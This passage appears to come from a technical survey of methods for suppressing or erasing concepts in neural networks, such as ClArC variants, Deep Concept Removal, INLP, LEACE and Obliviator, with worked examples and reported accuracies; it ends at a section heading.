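The top two heads make identical decisions, but the squared slope falls by three quarters from the first to the second. A network can therefore lower that penalty by shrinking all its scores, although the classification loss limits this because smaller scores make predictions less confident. In the bottom head, the ruler has a tenth of its original importance relative to the lesion. The squared slope is unchanged, but the cosine drops from 0.89 to 0.20.

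Gupta and colleagues also wanted to correct a layer directly, without going through the final answer. They sort the representations of each class into $K$ clusters, call the cluster centres $P_1,\dots,P_K$ the prototypes of the class, and replace the classification loss inside the cosine with the average squared distance to them:

$$L_p(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert a(x)-P_k\rVert^2$$

The gradient of this loss is $2(a(x)-\bar P)$, where $\bar P$ is the mean of the prototypes. The penalty is therefore large when an example differs from the centre of its class mainly along the concept direction. The penalty depends only on the representation, so it can work only if the layers that compute the representation can change, whereas RR-ClArC freezes them. The CAV could go out of date as these layers change, but Gupta and colleagues found that recomputing it during training made little difference.

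A concept activation vector (CAV) computed in a biased network may also fail to represent the intended concept. In the coloured-digit task, where every training zero is red, a network can fail to distinguish "red" from "red zero". Gupta and colleagues computed a CAV for red in such a network and found that its cosine similarity with plain red patches was −0.023, which is close to zero, so the CAV did not represent redness.

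Their remedy is to take the concept from a teacher, a large pretrained network whose training images included red in many contexts. They use DINO, an image model trained on unlabelled images. Its representations have a different format from the student's, so they train a small network to translate them, using only the 50 to 150 images in the concept dataset. They then fit a logistic regression to the translated representations to get the CAV, and train the student against it. In the translated space, red patches had a similarity of 0.287 with the CAV for red.

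On test digits with inverted colours, the uncorrected network got 0.1% right. The basic cosine penalty raised this to about 10%, roughly chance. Prototypes alone gave 27.0%, the teacher alone 30.9%, and the two together 41.8%. Adding a pixel-level penalty raised accuracy to 50.9%, compared with 31% for the explanation penalty of Rieger and colleagues. Even 50.9% is low for a task that an ordinary network trained on uncoloured digits does easily.

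The teacher must have learned the concept. When Gupta and colleagues used a teacher trained only on grey digits, the student reached just 23.6% accuracy. With a small, biased teacher, the student's accuracy fell from 40.5% when 5% of the teacher's training digits had the tell-tale colour to 23.6% when all of them did, which is worse than having no teacher.

The penalty helped less on faces. A network trained only on young women and old men to tell men from women scored 56.9% on old women and young men. The penalty raised this to 59.4% without the teacher and 63% with it.

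### Adding the concept to every example

The original ClArC methods, introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020), change the network's activations rather than the loss. Anders, Weber and colleagues distrusted penalties on explanations because other researchers had shown that a network can be retrained to produce almost any explanation map while its predictions stay the same. A penalty can therefore remove a concept from the explanation without changing the decision.

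Both of their methods use one operation. With a CAV $v$ of length 1 and a reference point $z$, they replace the representation $a$ with

$$a'=a-v\,\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big)$$

This moves every example to the same position along the CAV, that of $z$, and leaves all perpendicular directions alone.

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) applies the operation during fine-tuning, with $z$ set to the average representation of examples that contain the concept. The aim is to make the concept present in every class, so that it no longer helps to tell the classes apart. Anders and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that differ only in height. An artifact moves some points in one group to the right, and a logistic regression trained on both groups learns a tilted boundary that relies partly on the sideways shift. When they gave some points in the other group the same shift and continued training,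 the boundary became almost level again.

The details matter. In that illustration, both groups end up with some shifted and some unshifted points, so training can learn that the shift is irrelevant. Dreyer and colleagues describe A-ClArC as adding the concept to every example, and with a linear head this is less effective. Start from the head $m+2p+b$ with $b=0$ and set $p=1$ for all training pictures. The weight on $p$ and the constant $b$ now have the same effect on every score, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount. If the correct score is $m$ and the weight on $m$ stays put, training stops at

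$$m+p-1$$

This fits every fine-tuning example perfectly, but a ruler still adds 1 to the score at test time. Dreyer and colleagues say this kind of indirect pressure is why A-ClArC may only partly unlearn a concept. In most of their measurements, sensitivity dropped less with A-ClArC than with RR-ClArC.

### Projecting the concept out

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) needs no training. It inserts the same operation into the trained network, with $z$ now set to the average representation of examples *without* the concept. The head then receives every input's representation with the concept at the level typical of those examples.

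If the head is linear, with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the insertion amounts to a one-off edit of the head:

$$w'=w-(w\cdot v)\,v,\qquad b'=b+(w\cdot v)(v\cdot z)$$

With $v=(0,1)$ and no rulers in the reference pictures, this turns $m+2p$ into $m$, which is exactly the correction a developer would want.

The result depends on all other concepts lying perpendicular to the CAV, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. Suppose the concept dataset has more melanomas among its ruler pictures than among its other pictures, so that the CAV tilts to $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the average picture without a ruler is at $(0.3, 0)$. A melanoma with $m=1.5$ and no ruler scores 1.5 in the original classifier, above the threshold of 1. Its distance from the reference point along the tilted CAV is $0.6\times1.2=0.72$. Projection moves it to about $(1.07,-0.58)$, where the old head gives it a score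 of −0.08, so the corrected classifier misses the melanoma.

In *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues tested the assumption on networks where they could add the artifact themselves. One network learned to classify any synthetic bird picture with a green box as class 1. Clean pictures of class 1 birds also scored high along the green-box CAV, so suppressing that direction pushed them towards class 0. In a skin-lesion network, pictures of pale skin and white patches, which may be medically relevant, scored high along the CAV for light reflections.

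### Correcting only when a condition is met

Bareeva and colleagues respond by making the projection conditional. Their reactive version first runs the network normally and checks whether a correction seems necessary. If so, it applies P-ClArC and runs the remaining layers again. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer.

The condition can depend on the predicted class. Suppose that a network has learned to recognise horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Removing the hurdle direction also weakens stripes, which the network needs for recognising zebras. The developer can therefore project out hurdles only when the first answer is "horse". Alternatively, a small classifier can check whether the artifact is present, and the developer can require both conditions at once. A picture may also trigger several corrections. The CAVs of the detected artifacts then become the columns of a matrix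 $V$, and the method removes everything they span:

$$a'=a-V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a-z)$$

Unconditional projection can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. Bareeva and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of synthetic birds, with ten kinds of background object that appeared only beside one class. Projecting out all ten objects cut ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, but making the projection conditional on the object's presence kept accuracy at 92.6%. For EfficientNet-B0 on real skin lesions, removing the directions for plasters, skin markers and reflections cut clean accuracy from 85.3% to 51.5%, while requiring both conditions kept it at 84.4%.

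A correction applied only under certain conditions can fail to act when it should. Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every skin image in a test set, which reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 20.1%. Applying the projection to every image raised accuracy to 56.8%, but applying it only when both conditions were met raised it to just 27.4%. They attribute such shortfalls to conditions that did not always detect the problem. Even when the conditions are met, the projection can damage any useful features that share the concept's direction.

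### Training against an adversary

RR-ClArC and conditional projection leave the concept in the feature extractor's output. Adversarial training tries to keep it from getting there. It adds a second classifier, the adversary $g$, whose job is to predict the concept label $t_i$ from the representation. Training alternates between two steps:

$$\min_{g}\ \frac1N\sum_i \ell\big(g(a(x_i)),t_i\big)$$

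$$\min_{a,h}\ \frac1N\sum_i \ell\big(h(a(x_i)),y_i\big)-\frac1N\sum_i \ell\big(g(a(x_i)),t_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a classification loss and $y_i$ is the task label. The first step trains the adversary on a fixed representation. The second changes the feature extractor and head to improve task performance and make the concept harder for the adversary to predict. Ideally, the process ends when the adversary does no better than chance, though a new probe may still detect the concept afterwards.

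*Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) points out two drawbacks. The method needs concept labels for at least part of the training data. It also aims for independence within that data, so if the concept and label are correlated there, removing the concept damages what the classifier learns about the label.

*Debiasing Convolutional Neural Networks via Meta Orthogonalization* (David, Liu and Fong, 2020) avoids the contest by using a geometric penalty. The method trains a CAV for each class and another for the protected trait, and penalises the squared cosine between each class's CAV and the trait's. The CAVs are separate parameters, so penalising them directly would rotate them without changing the network. The method therefore takes one training step on the CAVs, treats the updated CAVs as a function of the network's weights, and passes the penalty's gradient back through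 that step to the weights.

One experiment compared adversarial training with the geometric method on pictures of scenes such as bowling alleys, with either a truck or a zebra pasted into each. The more unevenly the trucks and zebras were distributed in a class, the more an ordinary network's accuracy on that class depended on which object was in the picture. Both methods substantially reduced this accuracy gap when only one class was imbalanced. Adversarial training was better at hiding the pasted object from a classifier that read the network's final scores, but it left the angles between concept activation vectors (CAVs) almost the same as ordinary training did. When five or seven classes were almost totally imbalanced, the geometric method reduced the gap little or not at all.

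### Deep Concept Removal

Klochkov and colleagues train an adversary, a linear probe, on the CAV's separate concept dataset, so the classifier's training pictures need no concept labels. The developer can also choose concept examples in which the concept is unrelated to the task. For example, to remove gender from a network that recognises blond hair, they used only brown-haired people as concept examples.

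The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For a network with weights $W$, its solution at a given layer is

$$v^*(W)=\arg\min_v\ \frac{1}{N_C}\sum_{i=1}^{N_C}\ell\big(\sigma(v\cdot a_W(x_i)),t_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability and $N_C$ is the number of concept examples. The network then trains on

$$L_{\text{task}}(W)+\gamma\,\lVert v^*(W)\rVert^2$$

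If the layer contains no linear trace of the concept and the concept dataset is balanced, the best probe has weights of zero. A large weight means that the corresponding number in the representation helps to predict the concept. Shrinking the CAV (the vector of the probe's weights) towards zero should therefore remove the concept from the representation, though Klochkov and colleagues call the choice to penalize its length purely heuristic.

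The length of the CAV changes as the network changes, so its gradient has to account for how the best probe changes too. In ordinary adversarial training, the developer can treat the trained adversary as fixed while updating the network, because a small change in an optimal adversary does not alter its loss. The implicit function theorem gives the gradient of the CAV's length, but using it involves inverting a matrix with one row for every number in the layer, and some layers of ResNet-50 have 800,000. Klochkov and colleagues use an algebraic identity to replace this matrix with one that has only one row for each example in the concept sample.

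The network can lower the penalty without removing the concept. If it multiplies all its activations by 10, the probe needs weights only about a tenth as large, so the penalty falls. Klochkov and colleagues prevent this with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each activation to a standard spread across a batch of examples.

Even with normalisation, a network can shorten the CAV without removing the concept. Suppose that one number in the layer is $+1$ when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value used in most of the experiments, the squared length of the CAV is about 2.7. If the network copies this signal into 100 numbers, the probe spreads its weight among them. The squared length falls to about 0.28, while the probe becomes more confident about the concept. A developer therefore still has to measure the probe's accuracy, because a short CAV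 does not prove that the concept has been removed.

### Which layers to treat

"Deep" refers to applying the penalty at several layers. Klochkov and colleagues used striped digits to work out where to apply it. In the training images, the angle of the background stripes revealed which digit was shown. The test images had no stripes, so a network that relied on them would fail the test.

With the penalty on only the second-to-last layer, two of three simple networks reached about 97% to 98% accuracy, but the third reached only 84%. The third network's last convolutional layer reduces the representation from about 14,000 numbers to 3,000, a much sharper reduction than in the other two. Adding the penalty to the widest layer in the middle raised the third network's accuracy to around 98%. Klochkov and colleagues suspect that such a sharp reduction mixes the concept with useful features, so removing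 the concept damages those features too.

They conclude that the penalty should go on most of the layers just before a large drop in width. A 14-layer residual network, which widens and narrows repeatedly, has six such layers. The combinations of penalized layers that included at least four of these six gave test accuracies of roughly 86% to 96%. Several combinations that included one or none gave 20% to 47%, although those networks classified their striped training digits perfectly.

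The examples that define the concept don't have to resemble the task data. When Klochkov and colleagues defined stripes using handwritten letters instead of digits, accuracy dropped by only about 3 percentage points, even though this meant the network saw no digits without stripes before the test.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a dependence on a concept if few test examples break the usual pattern. Worst-group accuracy avoids this by dividing the test set into groups, one for each combination of class and concept, and reporting the lowest accuracy among them:

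$$\min_{c,\,y}\ \Pr\big(\text{correct}\mid \text{concept}=c,\ \text{class}=y\big)$$

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are a small group. Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Klochkov and colleagues also used the striped digits, this time with stripes on 95% of the training pictures, and digits whose colour is a stronger clue to the label than their shape.

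| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Striped digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 0.2 | 93.0 |
| Deep Concept Removal | 83.9 | 68.2 | 57.4 | 96.5 |
| Group-DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 72.7 | 96.0 |

Group-DRO trains directly for the worst group and needs to know the group of every training example, so it serves as a rough ceiling. On CelebA, Deep Concept Removal closed about half the gap between ordinary training and Group-DRO. On Waterbirds it did 17 points worse than ordinary training, and on the coloured digits its results had a standard deviation of 16.8 points between runs. The figures for ordinary training on CelebA and Waterbirds come from another research group's experiments, so small differences mean little, but this is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap.

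Klochkov and colleagues suggest that their method removes high-level concepts such as gender more easily than low-level ones such as colour or background, which are deeply embedded in the network. Four datasets are too few to confirm this, but the result shows that suppressing a spurious concept can make the classifier perform worse on the groups it should help.

The method did better with a group missing from training altogether. With all blond men removed from the CelebA training pictures, a ResNet-18 trained with the method recognised blond hair in 81.1% of the blond men in the test set, compared with 73.3% after ordinary training. Both figures varied by several points between runs. The method's main practical limits are that it takes a long time to train and scales poorly to larger networks.

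### Reserving a place for the concept in advance

All these methods have to find where a network represents a concept, which is why tilted CAVs and entangled features cause difficulties. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose the location before training so that a developer can later remove the concept.

They tested the idea on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The inputs were colours, the compressed representation had four or five numbers, and the concept was red. The network scales each representation $a$ to length 1. Training then adds an anchor term for examples labelled red,

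$$1-a\cdot v_{\text{red}}$$

where $v_{\text{red}}=(1,0,0,\dots)$ is the direction reserved for red. The term is zero when a red example points exactly that way. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough. Another term keeps the colours from bunching together by penalising the 100th power of the cosine between pairs. Two colours with a cosine of 0.99 incur a penalty of 0.37, while at 0.9 the penalty is practically zero.

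Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. Projection subtracts the red component from the representation while the network runs, much like P-ClArC. Ablation permanently zeroes all weights into and out of the representation's first number. The table shows how much each method raised the mean squared error of the reconstructed colours, which was close to zero beforehand.

| Design | Removal | Error for red | Error for cyan |
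|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | Projection | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Anchor only | Ablation | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Anchor and repulsion | Projection | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion | Ablation | +0.34 | 0.00 |

When training used only an anchor, ablation damaged cyan, the opposite of red, as badly as red. The anchor draws red to the first number but doesn't stop other colours from using it. The repulsion design therefore pushes every colour away from that number early in training, and lets the anchor bring red back once the space is clear. With this design, ablation left cyan intact, and the error for red was close to 1/3, the value expected if the network replaced red with a random colour.

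These figures describe the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs for each design, and ablation was less consistent across the runs than projection. The task was also easier than suppressing a ruler in a skin classifier. No label depended on red, so storing a second copy of it elsewhere would not have benefited the network, but the training terms would not have prevented one. Fraser and Wielopolski also warn that ablation may leave a trace. An input that relied on the deleted number could have an unusually small representation before the network rescales it, and someone inspecting those values might work out which concept was missing.

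## How is a concept erased from the embeddings a downstream classifier is given?

RR-ClArC and adversarial training change the weights of the network that contains the concept. A developer who trains a downstream classifier on someone else's model often can't change that model's weights and has only its embeddings, the fixed representations it supplies for each text or picture. To suppress a concept, the developer puts a function $r$ between the model and the classifier, so the classifier receives $r(a)$ instead of the embedding $a$. The results depend on whether the developer adds $r$ before or after training the classifier.

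Much of this research uses Bias in Bios, a collection of nearly 400,000 short online biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. The classifier should predict the profession, and the concept to erase is gender.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed training a linear probe for the concept, deleting the direction it uses, and repeating. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a filter-CAV $v_1$. Subtracting $v_1(v_1\cdot a)$ from every embedding makes this probe useless, because it now gives every input the same score. A new probe trained on the projected embeddings can usually still find the concept in another direction $v_2$, so the next round removes that too. The process stops when a new probe does no better than always giving the most common answer. The directions are perpendicular to one another,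 so for a yes-or-no concept the whole procedure amounts to

$$r(a)=a-\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,(v_i\cdot a)$$

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is a method for erasing a concept from embeddings. A probe's nullspace is the set of vectors whose score under the probe's weights is zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues first applied INLP to word vectors, using the words most strongly associated with "he" or "she". A linear probe distinguished the two groups with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns from data which directions to remove, reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. However, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy from the vectors after all 35 rounds.

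To use INLP with a trained classifier, the developer freezes the network, projects its embeddings, and retrains only the last linear layer, whose old weights may depend on the deleted directions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings of the biographies. Profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. For each profession, they also measured the gap between the shares of men and women whom the classifier recognised correctly. The root mean square of this gap over all professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

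How much accuracy falls after erasure depends on how closely the concept is tied to the label. In one test, INLP was used to erase dialect, a proxy for the author's race, from the embeddings of tweets being classified by sentiment. When dialect and sentiment were unlinked, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that loss occurred because the classifier could no longer use dialect to predict sentiment. But 67% is well below the 75% reached without the link, so the projection probably also removed real evidence of sentiment.

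### Why one direction can be enough

INLP needs many rounds partly because it deletes filter-CAVs. As the brightness example showed, these can differ from the concept's true direction, so deleting one leaves part of the difference between the groups.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) instead removed the difference between the two group averages, which is the pattern-CAV. One projection was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at preventing linear probes from detecting the concept in word vectors, and it changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

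Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works. In their definition of linear guardedness, no linear predictor $b+w\cdot a$ may beat the best constant guess on any convex loss. (Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises.) They then show that this is equivalent to zero covariance between the embedding and the concept label $t$. For a yes-or-no concept present in a share $\pi$ of the examples,

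$$\operatorname{cov}(a,t)=\pi(1-\pi)\,(\bar a_{\text{with}}-\bar a_{\text{without}})$$

so the covariance is zero exactly when both groups have the same average embedding.

With a convex loss, a linear predictor can't beat a constant guess if the two groups have the same average embedding. Because the predictor is linear, both groups then have the same average score. Each group's average loss is at least the loss at that score, so guessing that score for everyone does at least as well. If the average embeddings differ, adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant guess always lowers the cross-entropy.

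### The LEACE map

Any linear map that sends the pattern-CAV to zero therefore achieves linear guardedness. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the mean squared change. Its general form is

$$r(a)=a-W^{+}P\,W\,(a-\bar a)$$

Here $W$ whitens the embeddings, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. $P$ then picks out the part that covaries with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The developer can compute the whole map from averages and covariances, without training anything.

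For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. The formula then reduces to

$$r(a)=a-v_{\text{pat}}\,\frac{v_{\text{fil}}\cdot(a-\bar a)}{v_{\text{fil}}\cdot v_{\text{pat}}},\qquad v_{\text{fil}}=\Sigma^{-1}v_{\text{pat}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. LEACE uses the filter-CAV to estimate how much of the concept an embedding contains, and subtracts that amount along the pattern-CAV.

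Suppose that an embedding has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 2, and that their covariance is 1. Half of the examples contain the concept. Their average is $(1,0)$, and the average of the others is $(-1,0)$. The pattern-CAV is then $(2,0)$, the filter-CAV points along $(2,-1)$, and the LEACE formula simplifies to

$$r(a_1,a_2)=(a_2/2,\ a_2)$$

The first number carried the concept, so LEACE replaces it with the best linear guess based on the second.

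| Method | Result for the embedding (3, 2) | Remaining distance between group averages | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1.4, 2.8) | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 4.0 |
| Deleting the pattern-CAV | (0, 2) | 0 | 2.0 |
| LEACE | (1, 2) | 0 | 1.5 |

With a least-squares probe, INLP's first round leaves almost half of the original distance of 2 between the averages. Its second round has to delete everything that remains. LEACE and the simple projection both reduce this distance to zero, but LEACE alters the embeddings less.

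LEACE's smaller edit matters most when the layers that read the embedding are not retrained. If the developer trains a new linear classifier with no penalty on its weights, LEACE and the simple projection give the same predictions, because their outputs, $(a_2/2, a_2)$ and $(0, a_2)$, depend only on $a_2$ and each can be computed from the other.

### What LEACE changes in practice

On BERT embeddings of the biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of a linear gender probe to chance. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap also rose, to 0.158. One reason the gap can return is that linear guardedness applies to the dataset as a whole, so gender may still be detectable within a single profession, such as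 nursing.

LEACE also changes the interpretation of the amnesic-probing experiments on BERT. Belrose and colleagues repeated the removal of part-of-speech information, using 18 categories. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, yet a probe still did better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions. INLP damaged BERT's word prediction most at layer 6, whereas LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The INLP result at layer 6 may therefore be due more to the loss of other information than to BERT's use of parts of speech there.

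They also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Editing one layer changes the inputs to all later ones, so they fitted LEACE one layer at a time, using activations already edited at the earlier layers. This raised LLaMA-7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions had no visible effect. Spectral attribute removal, a similar method that ignores correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

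### Keeping the link to the task

LEACE minimises the total change to the embedding, whether or not the changed part matters for the task. SPLINCE adds a condition to protect the task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes the method as two constraints on covariance. With $P$ now standing for the linear part of the eraser and $y$ for the task label, they are

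$$P\operatorname{cov}(a,t)=0,\qquad P\operatorname{cov}(a,y)=\operatorname{cov}(a,y)$$

The first is linear guardedness. The second keeps the embedding's covariance with the task label exactly as it was.

In the two-number example, suppose the two numbers' covariance with the task label is $(1,1)$. LEACE outputs $(a_2/2,a_2)$, which reduces the covariance to $(0.5,1)$, so the first number loses half of its covariance with the label. SPLINCE outputs $(a_2,a_2)$, which keeps the covariance at $(1,1)$ but changes the embedding more, with a mean squared change of 2.0 instead of 1.5.

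This can help an existing classifier that relies on the first number. A linear classifier retrained without a weight penalty does not improve here, again because both outputs contain only $a_2$. The two constraints also conflict if the concept and the task label covary with the embedding along the same direction. In a training set where every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man, erasing gender linearly also erases the distinction between nurses and professors.

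### What linear guardedness leaves open

The guarantee covers linear predictors, and a downstream classifier with hidden layers isn't one. The 85.0% that a small network recovered after INLP is the kind of leak to expect. Even a linear classifier can expose the concept if it has several classes. Return to the case of two numbers that are each $+1$ or $-1$, with equal signs when there is a ruler and opposite signs when there is none. Both groups average $(0,0)$, so the embedding is linearly guarded. Now suppose that a classifier chooses among four diagnoses using these linear scores:

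| Diagnosis | Score | Chosen when the two numbers are | Ruler present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $a_1+a_2$ | +1, +1 | yes |
| B | $a_1-a_2$ | +1, −1 | no |
| C | $-a_1+a_2$ | −1, +1 | no |
| D | $-a_1-a_2$ | −1, −1 | yes |

Anyone who sees the diagnosis can tell whether there was a ruler. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell drew attention to such leaks in their 2023 study of log-linear guardedness, the version of the condition for classifiers that turn linear scores into probabilities and are trained with cross-entropy loss. Belrose and colleagues repeat the warning for a second classifier that takes the first one's probabilities as input.

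The choice of loss matters. On the same four points, a linear rule that answers "ruler" only when $a_1+a_2$ exceeds 1 is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Logistic regression would not find this rule, but a tester who searched directly for the most accurate linear boundary could.

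The guarantee is also limited to the data used to compute the map. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that INLP needs a large training set drawn from the same population as future inputs, and LEACE has the same weakness because it computes its averages and covariances from the training data. Suppose that at a new clinic, examples with the concept average 1 higher on the second number than examples without it. The fitted map still outputs $(a_2/2,a_2)$, so the group averages now differ by $(0.5,1)$ and a linear probe can detect the concept again.

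### From linear to nonlinear erasure

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the embedding, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the concept in encrypted form. Nonlinear methods are therefore designed to block the probes a tester could realistically train.

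One approach adapts INLP to neural-network probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a nonlinear probe $g$ whose score is zero when it is undecided, and moves each embedding towards that point:

$$a'=a-\frac{g(a)}{\lVert\nabla g(a)\rVert^2}\,\nabla g(a)$$

Erasing the concept with a linear probe that has no constant term is the same as applying the INLP projection. With a nonlinear probe, each embedding moves in its own direction, and the method alternates between training the probe and moving the embeddings until the probe can no longer detect the concept.

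Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, instead choose what to delete by comparing how much it matters for the concept, gender, and for the task, predicting occupation. They split the embeddings into a small number of components, such as 20, and train a neural network to predict gender from them. They then vary each component and measure how much the gender and occupation predictions change. They delete the components that matter most for gender relative to occupation and train a new occupation classifier on the rest. They argue that this destroys the information, so no model can recover it. That is true of the deleted components, but the remaining ones may still hold traces of gender, so the erasure still needs to be tested.

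### Obliviator

Zero covariance rules out a linear relation. To rule out nonlinear ones, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It measures covariance after passing both variables through a large family of smooth nonlinear functions. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the two variables are statistically independent. Its estimate from $n$ examples is

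$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{trace}(KHLH)$$

where $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of embeddings, $L$ holds the similarity of their concept labels, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The value is high when embeddings that lie close together tend to share a concept label.

Obliviator works in rounds of two steps. In the first, a small neural network turns each embedding into a new one, $z$, and trains to minimise

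$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z,t)-\tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,y)-\tau_a\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,a)$$

The first term removes the concept. The terms weighted by $\tau_y$ and $\tau_a$ preserve the links to the task label and the original embedding, and another term preserves the link to the current round's input. Without task labels, the developer drops the task-label term. In the second step, the method looks for functions of $z$ that correlate strongly with the information to be kept and have zero covariance with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. Networks trained in a single step stopped improving before they had fully erased gender.

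Akbari and colleagues tested erasure by trying to predict the erased concept from the resulting embeddings. They trained a neural network three times and a nonlinear SVM in seven settings, and reported the highest of the ten accuracies. On BERT embeddings fine-tuned for the task, after erasure with the best earlier method, a probe was still 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer across three datasets. On frozen embeddings, the margin was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator reduced the margin to close to zero in every case.

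Testing with several kinds of probe was necessary. In one trial, the neural-network probes performed at chance on embeddings from a single-step eraser, while an SVM recovered the concept with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks also recovered it after Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions.

Obliviator, like INLP, lowers the classifier's accuracy more when the concept is more strongly linked to the label. Akbari and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment and erased dialect until probes could predict it with only 55% accuracy. Sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5% when dialect and sentiment were not linked, and from 72.4% to 57.8% when they had an 80/20 link. Part of this loss comes from the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of how the concept and the embedding are related. Obliviator is also not theoretically guaranteed to reach the best trade-off between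 erasure and accuracy, or to erase the concept completely.

### Giving the concept to a decoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective. An encoder turns the embedding $a$ into $z$, and a decoder $d$ reconstructs $a$ from $z$ and the concept label $t$. Training minimises

$$\lVert a-d(z,t)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,t)$$

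averaged over the data. The decoder receives the concept label separately, so $z$ does not need to contain it. Everything else in the embedding has to pass through $z$, or the reconstruction suffers. The downstream classifier then receives $z$, and the method needs no task labels.

The argument for this objective comes from information theory. If $z$ is independent of the concept, the information it keeps about the embedding is

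$$I(a;z)=H(a\mid t)-H(a\mid z,t)$$

Here $H(a\mid t)$ is the uncertainty about the embedding once the concept is known, which the encoder can't change. $H(a\mid z,t)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $z$ is also known, and perfect reconstruction makes it zero. So if reconstruction is perfect and $z$ is exactly independent of the concept, $z$ keeps as much information about the embedding as any concept-free representation can.

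On the biographies, the method kept more profession information than Obliviator at similar levels of gender leakage. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time.

| Embeddings | Accuracy of the gender probe | Profession accuracy, encoder-decoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | about 76% | 50–70% |
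| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The ranges cover Obliviator with and without profession labels. For each method, Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. A profession classifier reached 80.5% accuracy on the original BERT embeddings, so erasure lowered its accuracy by about 6 points. For LLaMA the drop was only about 2 points, but the gender probe was still 9 points more accurate than guessing.

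The guarantee requires that the rest of the embedding be independent of the concept. These biographies don't meet that requirement, because some professions have many more women than others. Simai and colleagues simulated this violation by making the concept depend more and more on one of three hidden quantities. Probes for the concept stayed at chance throughout, but the embedding gradually lost the quantity tied to the concept while keeping the other two almost perfectly.

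Training also makes the embeddings only approximately independent of the concept. On a dataset for detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, a neural-network probe recovered dialect from the erased embeddings with 52.9% accuracy, an SVM with 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%, where guessing gives 50.1%. Simai and colleagues then ran a statistical test of independence on 20 separate samples. The test detected no dependence with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 it detected dependence in 13 of the 20, when about one would be expected by chance. The erased embeddings still contain some information about dialect, though far less than the originals.

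### Switching off sparse features

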